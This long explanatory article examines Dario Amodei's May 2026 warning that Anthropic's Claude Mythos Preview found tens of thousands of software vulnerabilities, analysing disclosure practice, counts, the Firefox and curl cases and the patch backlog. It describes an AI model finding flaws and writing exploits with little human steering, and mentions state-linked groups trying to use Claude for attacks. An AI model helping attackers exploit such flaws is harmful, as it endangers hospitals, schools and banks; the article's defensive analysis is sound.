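# Dario Amodei's May 2026 warning about software vulnerabilities found by AI

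## What did Amodei say, and what did he mean?

On 5 May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience of financiers in New York that one of the company's models had found tens of thousands of security flaws in software, and that only a small fraction had been fixed. He said Chinese AI models would catch up in perhaps six to twelve months, which left about that long to fix the rest. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, four weeks earlier and had given it only to selected organisations because it feared criminals or hostile states might misuse it.

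Amodei gave the warning at a livestreamed event, "The Briefing: Financial Services". Anthropic's event page, *The Briefing*, lists the intended viewers as chief information officers and heads of innovation at financial institutions. Amodei shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, the largest bank in the United States. Andrew Ross Sorkin, a CNBC host and New York Times journalist, interviewed them and began by asking whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted. Both men paused and the crowd laughed, according to Lichtenberg (2026), who reported from the room for Fortune in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*. The audience knew what Sorkin meant. On the day Anthropic announced the model, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called the heads of the big banks to an emergency meeting about it, according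 to the trade news site Banking Dive.

Neither guest answered yes or no. Amodei called the risks "very real" and then made a several-step argument that is hard to judge without knowing a few computer security terms.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner did not intend. The formal definition, which the US standards agency NIST reproduces in *Vulnerabilities*, requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read what should be private, alter what should not change, or knock the system offline. Many bugs allow none of these and so are not vulnerabilities.

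PaperTray, an invented example, is a free, open-source program that opens scanned documents. Its maintainers are two volunteers who look after it in the evenings and decide what goes into it. A hospital, a bank and a school district run PaperTray inside larger systems, though the school district doesn't know it does. The code contains an eleven-year-old mistake that lets a document malformed in a certain way make the program carry out instructions hidden in the document.

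An AI model reads the code and flags the mistake. This is only a candidate finding, because the model may have misread the code, or it may be impossible for any outside document to reach the faulty line. A security researcher spends a day checking the finding, a step known as triage, and concludes that the flaw is real and serious. The flaw is now a zero-day as Anthropic uses the term, meaning a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers. Others use it only for a flaw that attackers are using before a fix exists. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the handling of vulnerabilities since 1988, avoids the term in its guide to the subject.

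So far nobody has an exploit, which BSA, the software industry's trade association, defines as a program or sample code that makes a vulnerable system behave in ways its owner did not intend or foresee. Writing an exploit can take more skill than finding the flaw, and many vulnerabilities never get one.

The researcher writes privately to the two volunteers and keeps quiet until they have released a fix or an agreed deadline has passed. This is called coordinated disclosure. Publishing straight away would alert the hospital and the bank before they had a fix to install, and it would alert attackers too. In its guide, CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until one is available. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defends coordinated disclosure as the best available balance, because users deserve to know about defects in the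 software they run, but hasty publication exposes them to attack.

After a month the volunteers release a new version with the faulty line rewritten, a change called a patch. The flaw also gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the international public list of vulnerabilities. According to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the list, an authorised body assigns the flaw a number and adds a description with references, and the programme then posts the record. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability has one record, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. A flaw that its finder is still keeping private has no published record, so a count of CVE records in May 2026 would have missed most of the flaws Amodei was talking about.

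PaperTray now has a fix, but all three organisations are still running the old version. The hospital installs the patch that night. The bank tests it for two weeks, because a bad update could stop payments. The school district never installs it. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* calls those responsible for installing patches deployers, to distinguish them from the vendor who writes the patch. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine.

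"Fixed" can therefore mean that a patch has been released or that it has been installed, and Amodei seems to have used both meanings. When he told the audience that "only a small fraction have been fixed", he most likely meant that few maintainers had released a patch, since Anthropic can see whether a patch is out but not whether a school has installed it. But when he spoke of the time left "to fix all these vulnerabilities", and of schools and hospitals as the likely victims, he seems to have included installation, because a patch doesn't protect a school or hospital until somebody installs it.

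### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first learned of Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, through a leak in March 2026, when Fortune found a draft blog post in an unsecured data store that anyone could search. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Fortune (2026) recalled at the end of April that software and financial shares fell heavily afterwards.

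The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. It described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill at writing and reasoning about code also made it very good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, mostly without human steering. Anthropic reported that the model had already turned up thousands of serious flaws, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

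The company decided against a general release. Under Project Glasswing it gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work: eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In New York, Amodei said it was a misconception that Anthropic lacked the computing power to give everyone access at once, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. He said Mythos used a tiny share of Anthropic's computing, and that the company could easily expand that share tenfold. Anthropic has since loosened the limits on access. In October 2026 it began moving Glasswing members into a broader programme with three tiers of access, which also covers newer models.

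### The argument in steps

No single report has all of what Amodei said. Put together, the accounts give this chain:

1. Mythos Preview has found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities.
2. Developers have fixed only a small fraction of them.
3. Announcing the unfixed ones would help attackers, so Anthropic is keeping them private.
4. Other American labs are one to three months behind Anthropic, and Chinese models maybe six to twelve.
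5. There are therefore about six to twelve months in which to fix the vulnerabilities.
6. Failure would mean many more breaches, and heavier losses from ransomware (malicious software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays) at schools, hospitals and banks.
7. Success would leave the world safer than it was before, because "there's only so many bugs to find" and because models like Mythos can write more secure code.

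These claims are of very different kinds. The number of vulnerabilities and the share fixed are factual claims, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check them in May 2026. The number was also less certain than the headlines suggested. In Lichtenberg's transcription, Amodei first said "thousands, probably by now tens of thousands", and only later "these tens of thousands". He did not say whether the total included findings that people had not yet confirmed. The only count he gave for a named product was nearly 300, for the Firefox browser.

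The reason for secrecy is the least controversial step, at least as a general principle, because coordinated disclosure ordinarily relies on the same reasoning. The scale was new. A researcher who keeps one flaw in PaperTray secret for a month is following normal practice, but nobody designed that practice for a company keeping tens of thousands of flaws secret in software that a large part of the world runs.

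Amodei based the deadline for repairs on when Chinese models would catch up with Mythos Preview, although he expected a rival American lab to match it by August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying that the limit was six to twelve months, which meant November or the following May, "because the Chinese models will catch up by that time". The quotation does not include a reason for leaving out the American labs, but the April announcement suggests one. In it, Anthropic located the danger in the spread of these abilities to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely. An American lab could restrict its model, as Anthropic had done, but several of the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so the maker cannot withdraw them afterwards. Amodei also told the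 audience that, six months earlier, Anthropic had caught Chinese state-linked groups trying to use Claude to attack American technology companies.

The inference from "Chinese models are six to twelve months behind" to "we have six to twelve months" depends on people who mean harm soon getting access to a Chinese model of equal skill. That is plausible, but a Chinese company could keep its best model to itself. The inference also depends on American labs keeping their own models under control in the meantime.

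Amodei presented the lag as a guess, prefacing it with "would guess" and "maybe", as Lichtenberg recorded. Some of the coverage dropped both qualifiers, and the PYMNTS headline gave a flat six months instead of a range.

It is also unclear when the six to 12 months begin. Early customers were testing Mythos Preview by March, so Chinese models that are six to 12 months behind would reach its level between September 2026 and March 2027. But in the PYMNTS quotation, Amodei spoke of handling the problem "in six to 12 months", which counts from the day of the event and gives a window of 5 November 2026 to 5 May 2027. These later dates are the fairer test of what he told the audience.

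Amodei's window was an estimate of the time available for repairs, and he didn't estimate how long the repairs would take. Anthropic had been more pessimistic in April, when it wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. Dimon thought that JPMorganChase, with all its money and staff, could probably deal with its own applications in "a year or so". These remarks imply that much of the world's software would still have vulnerabilities when the window closed, even if everyone worked hard. If so, the practical question was which ones to fix first.

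Amodei's hopeful ending rests on two ideas. The first is that the supply of bugs is finite, so a good enough search will eventually run out of things to find. PYMNTS quoted him as saying that the depth "doesn't go forever". The second is that people will use models like Mythos to rewrite old code and to write new code that is secure by design. The first idea is not enough without the second, because programmers keep producing software, and if the new code is as faulty as the old, it will keep adding bugs. Amodei also made the hopeful outcome conditional. According to a CNBC report reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, he spoke of "a moment of danger" that could lead to "a better world" if people responded to it correctly.

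### What Dimon answered, and where the reports disagree

Dimon told Sorkin, "Cyber is our biggest risk", and added that it had been for years and that AI had made it worse. He called Mythos "very high risk". Banking Dive reported that he also described the danger as "a temporary thing", part of a "transitory period".

Dimon's tone on this subject has varied. At the start of April, after a briefing on the then-unreleased model, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that AI agents make cyber risk "far worse". On an earnings call later that month he played down the risk, as American Banker noted. By October he was saying the risk had risen tenfold, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). A tenfold rise can still be temporary, so he has not exactly contradicted himself. But in May he gave no date for the end of the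 transitory period, so his reassurance is hard to test.

Reporters who covered the event gave different figures. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei guessed one to three months for the other American labs, while American Banker reports "about three months". *Anthropic's "The Briefing"*, by Mark Tauschek and Helena Lang, analysts at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, also gives one to three months, so the range is probably what he said. Lichtenberg and CNBC put the number of Firefox flaws that an earlier model had found at about 20, while American Banker puts it at about 30.

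American Banker and Banking Dive interpreted a remark by Dimon in opposite ways. American Banker read it as praise for Anthropic for giving people a chance to study the model and make plans. Banking Dive read it as a call for Amodei to release more details, but that reading relies on several words its reporter added to the quotation in brackets. Praise seems more likely, since JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and already had the model.

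These differences don't affect the main points of the warning. Every account that gives a figure for China's lag puts it at six to twelve months, and those that quote Amodei on repairs agree that only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities had been fixed.

### A warning at a product launch

Anthropic had new products to sell that day. Its *Agents for financial services* announced ten ready-made AI agents for jobs such as building pitchbooks, checking clients' identities and closing the books at the end of the month, along with add-ins for Microsoft's office programs and links to more providers of financial data. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026) described the launch as part of a push to win over Wall Street, and reported that shares in the data company FactSet fell by as much as 8.1 per cent after the announcement. The day before, Anthropic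 had unveiled a joint venture with Goldman Sachs and two private equity firms, reportedly worth $1.5 billion. Dimon, a guest at the event, was also a customer. Lichtenberg's *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (2026) reported that he told the audience he had spent part of the weekend using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a dashboard on the Treasury market.

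The warning could have been a form of advertising. A model that finds flaws experts missed for 27 years is impressive, and a bank frightened of such flaws may want to buy from the company that found them. Emily Chang put the charge of "good marketing" to Amodei in an interview published in June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said that releasing Mythos would have helped Anthropic commercially and that the company had held it back because of the cyber risks. His point is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the charge. The agents on sale in New York ran best with a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had already published a commercial price for Mythos Preview. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

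Tauschek and Lang suspect a bias in the opposite direction. They think Anthropic published research alarming enough to set off emergency briefings among regulators, then presented the same situation to paying customers as a manageable patching job. Their suspicion has some merit, since a vendor does not want to scare buyers out of using AI, but they probably overstate the change. The April announcement also included some optimism, on the grounds that the same abilities would help defenders find and fix flaws, and Amodei's remarks about ransomware in hospitals were not reassuring.

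A commercial motive could thus have led Amodei to exaggerate the danger or to play it down, and the setting alone does not show which. The setting is still a reason not to take Anthropic's private figures on trust, especially the tens of thousands. But Anthropic had made the main claims before the sales event. Four weeks earlier, it had reported in writing the discovery of thousands of flaws and its fear that such abilities would soon spread. It had also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the vulnerabilities fixed.

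## How many vulnerabilities had been found?

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on 22 May 2026, seventeen days after Amodei spoke. They support "tens of thousands" as a count of the possible vulnerabilities that people using Mythos Preview had flagged. Outside experts had checked and confirmed fewer than 2,000 of them.

According to Anthropic, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in their own software that were of high or critical severity, the top two grades on a four-step scale. Anthropic had separately run the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of those as high or critical.

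The figures from the two searches add up to more than 33,000, and Amodei probably had a sum like this in mind. But the two figures count different things. The partners' figure leaves out medium- and low-severity flaws, which can be the majority. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, and only 400 of them were high or critical. A full count for all the partners might therefore be well above 10,000. The open-source figure, by contrast, is too high because it includes everything the model suspected. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct "crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced before any triage.

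*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) warns against treating such counts as equivalent. It separates a candidate report from an accepted vulnerability, which the maintainer or the responsible security team has confirmed. An exploitable vulnerability must also have a credible path of attack, and an exploit chain combines several flaws and techniques into working access. People tend to call all of these "bugs" in public debate. Amodei also blurred these distinctions when he said Anthropic had "identified these tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", since most of the open-source total were candidates.

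### What the outside reviewers confirmed

Anthropic engaged six security research firms to check the open-source findings by reproducing each fault and regrading its severity. By 22 May the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of those assessed, they judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be both real and high or critical.

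Anthropic then projected the result onto the whole group:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

The company rounded this to "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities in open-source code, not counting any the partners had found. About 2,800 of the 3,900 were an estimate, extrapolated from the assessed findings to the 4,450 that nobody had yet assessed.

If the 1,752 were a random sample, the projection would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, or roughly 120 vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not explain how it chose them. A triage team might reasonably start with the findings that look most dangerous or have the clearest evidence, and the rest would then be confirmed at a lower rate. If that rate were half as high, the total would drop to about 2,500. The projection also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, some of which reviewers would probably have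 upgraded, and this makes it too low. The evidence supports "a few thousand" but not a figure as exact as 3,900.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software, and its counts for 2 November can be compared with those from May. Both sets of counts cover all severities, so the May numbers are slightly higher than the ones above.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
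|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |

By November, the firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings as in May, but the number of unreviewed findings had grown by half. The November totals also include findings from later Mythos-class models and other Claude models, so the growth is not due to Mythos Preview alone.

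Anthropic counts a finding as "confirmed", or a true positive, even if somebody else had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the faulty code isn't normally reachable. It cautions that the number of confirmed findings is only one proxy for impact. In November it also lowered three of its other totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported to maintainers were duplicates of one another.

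Severity ratings depend heavily on who assigns them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security data company VulnCheck, reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws graded by both Claude and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see.

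On the November dashboard, Claude had rated 1,430 of the findings reviewed by outside firms high or critical, and the firms agreed on 1,373 of them, or 96 per cent. Much of the apparent large improvement since May may come from selection, because the comparison covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. The company gives priority to serious findings, so many of those that the firms downgraded may never have been included.

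### The Firefox case

Firefox, the one product for which Amodei gave a number, is also the best documented case, because its developer, Mozilla, published its own account.

Amodei compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 over nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Twenty-two were vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. This fits the "roughly 20" that Lichtenberg reported from the event. American Banker's figure of about 30 may reflect a later count. In April, VulnCheck listed 28 Firefox CVE records that credited the same Anthropic team, 22 published in February and six in March.

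For Mythos Preview, "almost 300" was a fair rounding. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found by the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed a few dozen more of the model's finds in other April releases, which would bring the total to around 300. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

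The rise from 22 to 271 reflects a change in search method as well as a better model. Anthropic's researchers did the first search themselves, in two weeks. Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model proposes a bug, then writes and runs a test to check whether it is real. The system discards suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce. Mozilla had already found many flaws this way with Opus 4.6 before it switched to Mythos Preview, and it credits both its better techniques and the better model.

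Mozilla uses the high-severity rating for flaws that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. It generally assigns the rating from the symptoms of a crash and doesn't build an exploit to test it. A single such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser runs each website's code inside a restricted compartment called a sandbox. An attacker generally has to combine several flaws to get out, so the 180 high-severity bugs did not amount to 180 ways to take over a computer.

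Some of the bugs had gone undetected for 15 or 20 years. Finding so many at once was new, but Mozilla said it had seen no bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

The count of 271 bugs is probably the most trustworthy figure for Mythos Preview, because Mozilla examined and fixed the bugs in its own software. It is still a poor basis for estimating how many the model would find in other projects, since few open-source projects have Mozilla's staff or testing equipment.

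### The missing CVE records

If Anthropic had found thousands of flaws, some should have appeared in the public CVE list. In mid-April, about a week after the Glasswing announcement, VulnCheck searched the whole list for "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools and related products. The other 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it, but only one of them, for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, explicitly named Glasswing.

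In April, it was too early for this to count heavily against Anthropic. The company follows the industry's convention of publishing a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Under those terms, most flaws the model found in the weeks around the announcement would have stayed private until the summer.

CVE records are also a bad way to count bugs. The usual rule is one record per vulnerability, but Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and it put 316 of those fixed in Firefox 150 under three records. Mozilla notes that some browser makers create no records for bugs they find themselves. The credits field follows no common standard either, so a Glasswing partner could fix hundreds of flaws in its own product without any record mentioning Anthropic. Garrity reported in *The First CVE Wave* that records had risen sharply in 2026 at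 several suppliers, by 157 per cent at Mozilla and 563 per cent for Google's Chrome. He thought the increase was consistent with wider use of AI but could not attribute all of it to AI, let alone to one model.

The defence based on deadlines has weakened over time. In August, on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity and the host were still asking where the Glasswing vulnerabilities were, since they should have been going public by then. By 2 November, maintainers and other authorities had issued 230 CVE records for Anthropic's open-source findings and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are similar notices on the code-hosting site. Some findings have both, so at most 733 had a public identifier, while reviewers had confirmed 6,009. Much of the gap exists because Anthropic had told maintainers about only some of its findings, and maintainers had patched few of those.

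Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, made a broader complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote on 8 June that there was "something fishy about the data" that he did not understand. He was puzzled that Anthropic had found so many flaws and that almost none had a patch, and he objected that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

He did not identify an error, and slow repair is a plausible explanation for the gap that puzzled him. His objection to the secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe unpatched flaws, but it could have published summary statistics without helping attackers, such as how many of the partners' 10,000 findings a person had checked or how many each partner had found. Those findings are the largest group of serious vulnerabilities in the May update and have the least evidence behind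 them. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its terms in May to let the partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, so the partners could publish some of this information themselves.

### One project's experience

Daniel Stenberg based his objection on direct experience. He leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours on them. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real but low-severity vulnerability.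 He concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

One project is a small sample, as he acknowledged, and curl is an unusual project. Other AI tools had prompted two or three hundred bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that many in the industry took the result as a sign of curl's robust security. That is a reasonable defense of the model's ability to find flaws, but a weaker one of the report's use of the word "confirmed", since four of its five entries turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

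A larger test followed in November, when curl joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. The first email reported 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic's analysis had graded as low. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the maintainers found five were vulnerabilities, 36 were "just bugs", three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

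The verdict helps reconcile curl's experience with Anthropic's high confirmation rates. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) pointed to a real defect, which is close to the rate at which the outside firms confirm findings, but the maintainers considered only 11 per cent to be vulnerabilities. The firms' rate isn't the same measure as the 91 per cent, because they are supposed to confirm vulnerabilities and not just bugs. But it includes flaws that a maintainer would dismiss as outside the project's concerns, so it probably overstates how many findings maintainers would accept. The gap should be narrower elsewhere, because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability and almost all the findings in this batch were at the bottom of the scale.

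### What the hash ledger can prove

Anthropic publishes a ledger of cryptographic hashes as its main answer to the criticism that its claims have to be taken on trust. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the string or write a second document that produces the same string.

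Suppose Anthropic had found the PaperTray flaw in April. It would write a document giving the project's name, the location of the fault, how to reproduce it and how serious it seemed, and then publish only the document's hash. An attacker reading the hash would learn nothing about PaperTray. In July, after the volunteers had released their patch, Anthropic would publish the document itself, and anyone could run it through the same function. If the result matched the earlier hash, Anthropic must have had that exact document when it published the hash, so it could not have copied the details from someone else's announcement in June.

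A hash proves little else. It cannot show that the flaw is real or serious, since a mistaken report can be hashed as easily as a correct one. Two hashed documents may describe the same bug, and a document that hasn't been published might not describe a bug. Anthropic does not name the model in these documents, so a match cannot show that Mythos Preview found the flaw.

The "date committed" on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic states that this date can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. Independent proof of the date would require a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list on 23 May, does at least record the ledger's size at the start, which was up to 1,611 entries.

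Anthropic's records of the flaws have been incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the only one publicly tied to Glasswing in April, and that ten entries had passed the 90-day mark with their details still hidden. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so the delay may not have breached it, and the FreeBSD flaw now appears on the dashboard. In late summer, Garrity found that several of the ledger's totals differed from the dashboard's and that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

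Garrity also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than the 202 it had marked as fixed, which made him doubt the company's high confirmation rate. However, Anthropic withdraws an entry not only when it retracts a finding, but also when the bug was already known or when an edit to the document produces a new hash. Without the reason for each withdrawal, nobody can tell how many of the 245 were mistakes.

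The ledger is also too short to settle the original claim. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November, including some withdrawn entries and duplicates, and it covers only open-source findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Even if every entry were a genuine vulnerability, the ledger would document thousands, not tens of thousands.

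## Why are most of the vulnerabilities still unfixed?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12.4 per cent. On 22 May, it had reported 1,596 and knew of patches for 97, or 6.1 per cent. The share with a known patch had about doubled, but the number without one had about tripled because Anthropic had reported so many more. Amodei's remark that only a small fraction had been fixed was still accurate in November.

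The main reason is that a model can now find flaws with little human help, while triage, reporting and repair still take people's time.

### Where a finding waits

If Mythos Preview had flagged the old mistake in PaperTray, the invented document program, the finding would have joined a list of candidates and probably stayed there. Between May and November, the list grew by about 640 findings a week, while the outside security firms reviewed about 190. At the start of November, roughly 28,000 candidates had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer.

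If a firm does pick up the PaperTray finding and confirms it, a researcher checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the two volunteers. Even then, the report may not go out. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Somebody had already reported some of the other 4,147. Anthropic also says it is holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

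Most reports go directly to maintainers without being checked by the outside firms. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings this way by November, and it warns that these may include false positives. In May it described all such reports as sent at the maintainers' request, but in November it gave such requests as only one of the reasons. Anthropic's current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, states that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding the company reports. That is hard to reconcile with the reports sent directly to maintainers, unless Anthropic's own staff now check them.

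The next step is a reply from the maintainers, which Anthropic counts as an acknowledgement. Maintainers had answered 91 per cent of the reports by 22 May but only 71 per cent by 2 November, and the number of unanswered reports rose from 145 to 1,452. Some of those reports were recent, and a few maintainers fix a bug without replying, but the tenfold rise suggests that many projects were struggling even to read the reports.

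The last step is the patch. The table shows Anthropic's counts for May and November, with the average weekly change over the 164 days between them.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 | +60 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | +89 |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | +93 |
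| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

Patching is much slower than human triage, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. Triage limits how many reports go out, but if the firms triaged twice as fast, most of the extra reports would wait with the maintainers instead of with Anthropic.

### The backlog as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this situation well. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, applied it to vulnerabilities that AI finds. In his model the backlog grows by the number of findings that arrive and shrinks by the number that people repair, and repairs can never exceed a fixed capacity. For the maintainers' backlog, the sum is:

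1,499 + 3,491 new reports − 532 new patches = 4,458

Anthropic reported vulnerabilities more than six times as fast as they were patched. A team can catch up after a temporary surge if it can fix vulnerabilities faster than they arrive on average. But if reports keep arriving faster than the team can fix them, the backlog keeps growing.

At their past rate of 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. To clear it by 5 May 2027, the end of Amodei's window, they would have to patch about 170 vulnerabilities a week, more than seven times that rate.

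This calculation is rough. Anthropic removed duplicates from its November total, so maintainers received more than 149 reports a week. But the backlog includes false positives and bugs that maintainers have good reason to leave alone, so fewer than 4,458 patches would clear it. Maintainers might also fix bugs faster if they dropped other work. None of these corrections is likely to close a sixfold gap.

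Faghani's model also includes a second way in which overload does harm. When findings arrive faster than a team can triage them, the team gets worse at picking out the dangerous ones. He writes the quality of triage as

Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

where L is the load divided by the team's triage capacity, and γ is how badly the team copes with overload. The formula applies when L is above 1; below that, quality stays at its maximum of 1. If γ is 1 and the load is twice the capacity, quality falls to one half. The exact formula is an assumption, and Faghani did not fit it to data from real teams, but the effect is familiar to anyone with an overfull inbox. It matters here because maintainers cannot fix everything before the window closes, so they need to fix the worst flaws first.

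His simulation gives some reason to invest in repair. It followed 260 linked computer systems while AI found flaws at eight times the normal rate. Doubling repair capacity gave an average backlog of 0.33 per system, while weakening the connections between systems instead gave 0.88. But the simulated systems belong to a single organisation. Doubling the capacity of open-source maintainers would bring them to about 45 patches a week, still far below 149.

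### Anthropic's three explanations

When Anthropic published its May update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs it had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number.

The first was that it was too early to judge, because most of the 90-day disclosure period remained. This was a fair point in May, but it is now a weak one. By 2 November, every report in the May count was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, only 39 per cent of the reports would have a patch. The true share must be lower because some of the patches were for later reports, though removing duplicates from the May count would raise it a little.

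Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and the company then relies on Claude to spot the change in the code. It has surely missed some, but most of the reported flaws would still be unpatched unless it had missed about 1,900 patches, three for every one it knew of.

The company's third explanation was that the system for fixing vulnerabilities was overloaded, and that even what it called a relatively slow pace of disclosure was adding to the load. Several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches. The later figures support this explanation best.

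Anthropic added that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch. That average probably understates the usual time, because in May it could only include bugs that maintainers had already patched, and those were the quick ones. The other 455 serious bugs had no repair time yet.

Maintainers were short of time before Mythos Preview existed, partly because people were using cheaper AI tools to send them worthless reports. At curl, only about 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 identified real vulnerabilities. Better models have improved the reports, but OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) described maintainers as having to sort through more of them, more quickly, "with the same limited time and resources".

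Anthropic now promises in its policy to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large volume of findings, but the policy also shortens the deadlines. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of the current 90. A maintainer who is making progress may get a 14-day extension. Shorter deadlines may lead busy maintainers to give security a higher priority, but they do not give maintainers more time to work on it. If maintainers keep fixing flaws at the same pace, more flaws will become public before they are patched.

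### How other programmes compare

The widest survey of the evidence on repair is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026). The team, which includes researchers at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, published it in November. Its two main parts deserve different degrees of trust.

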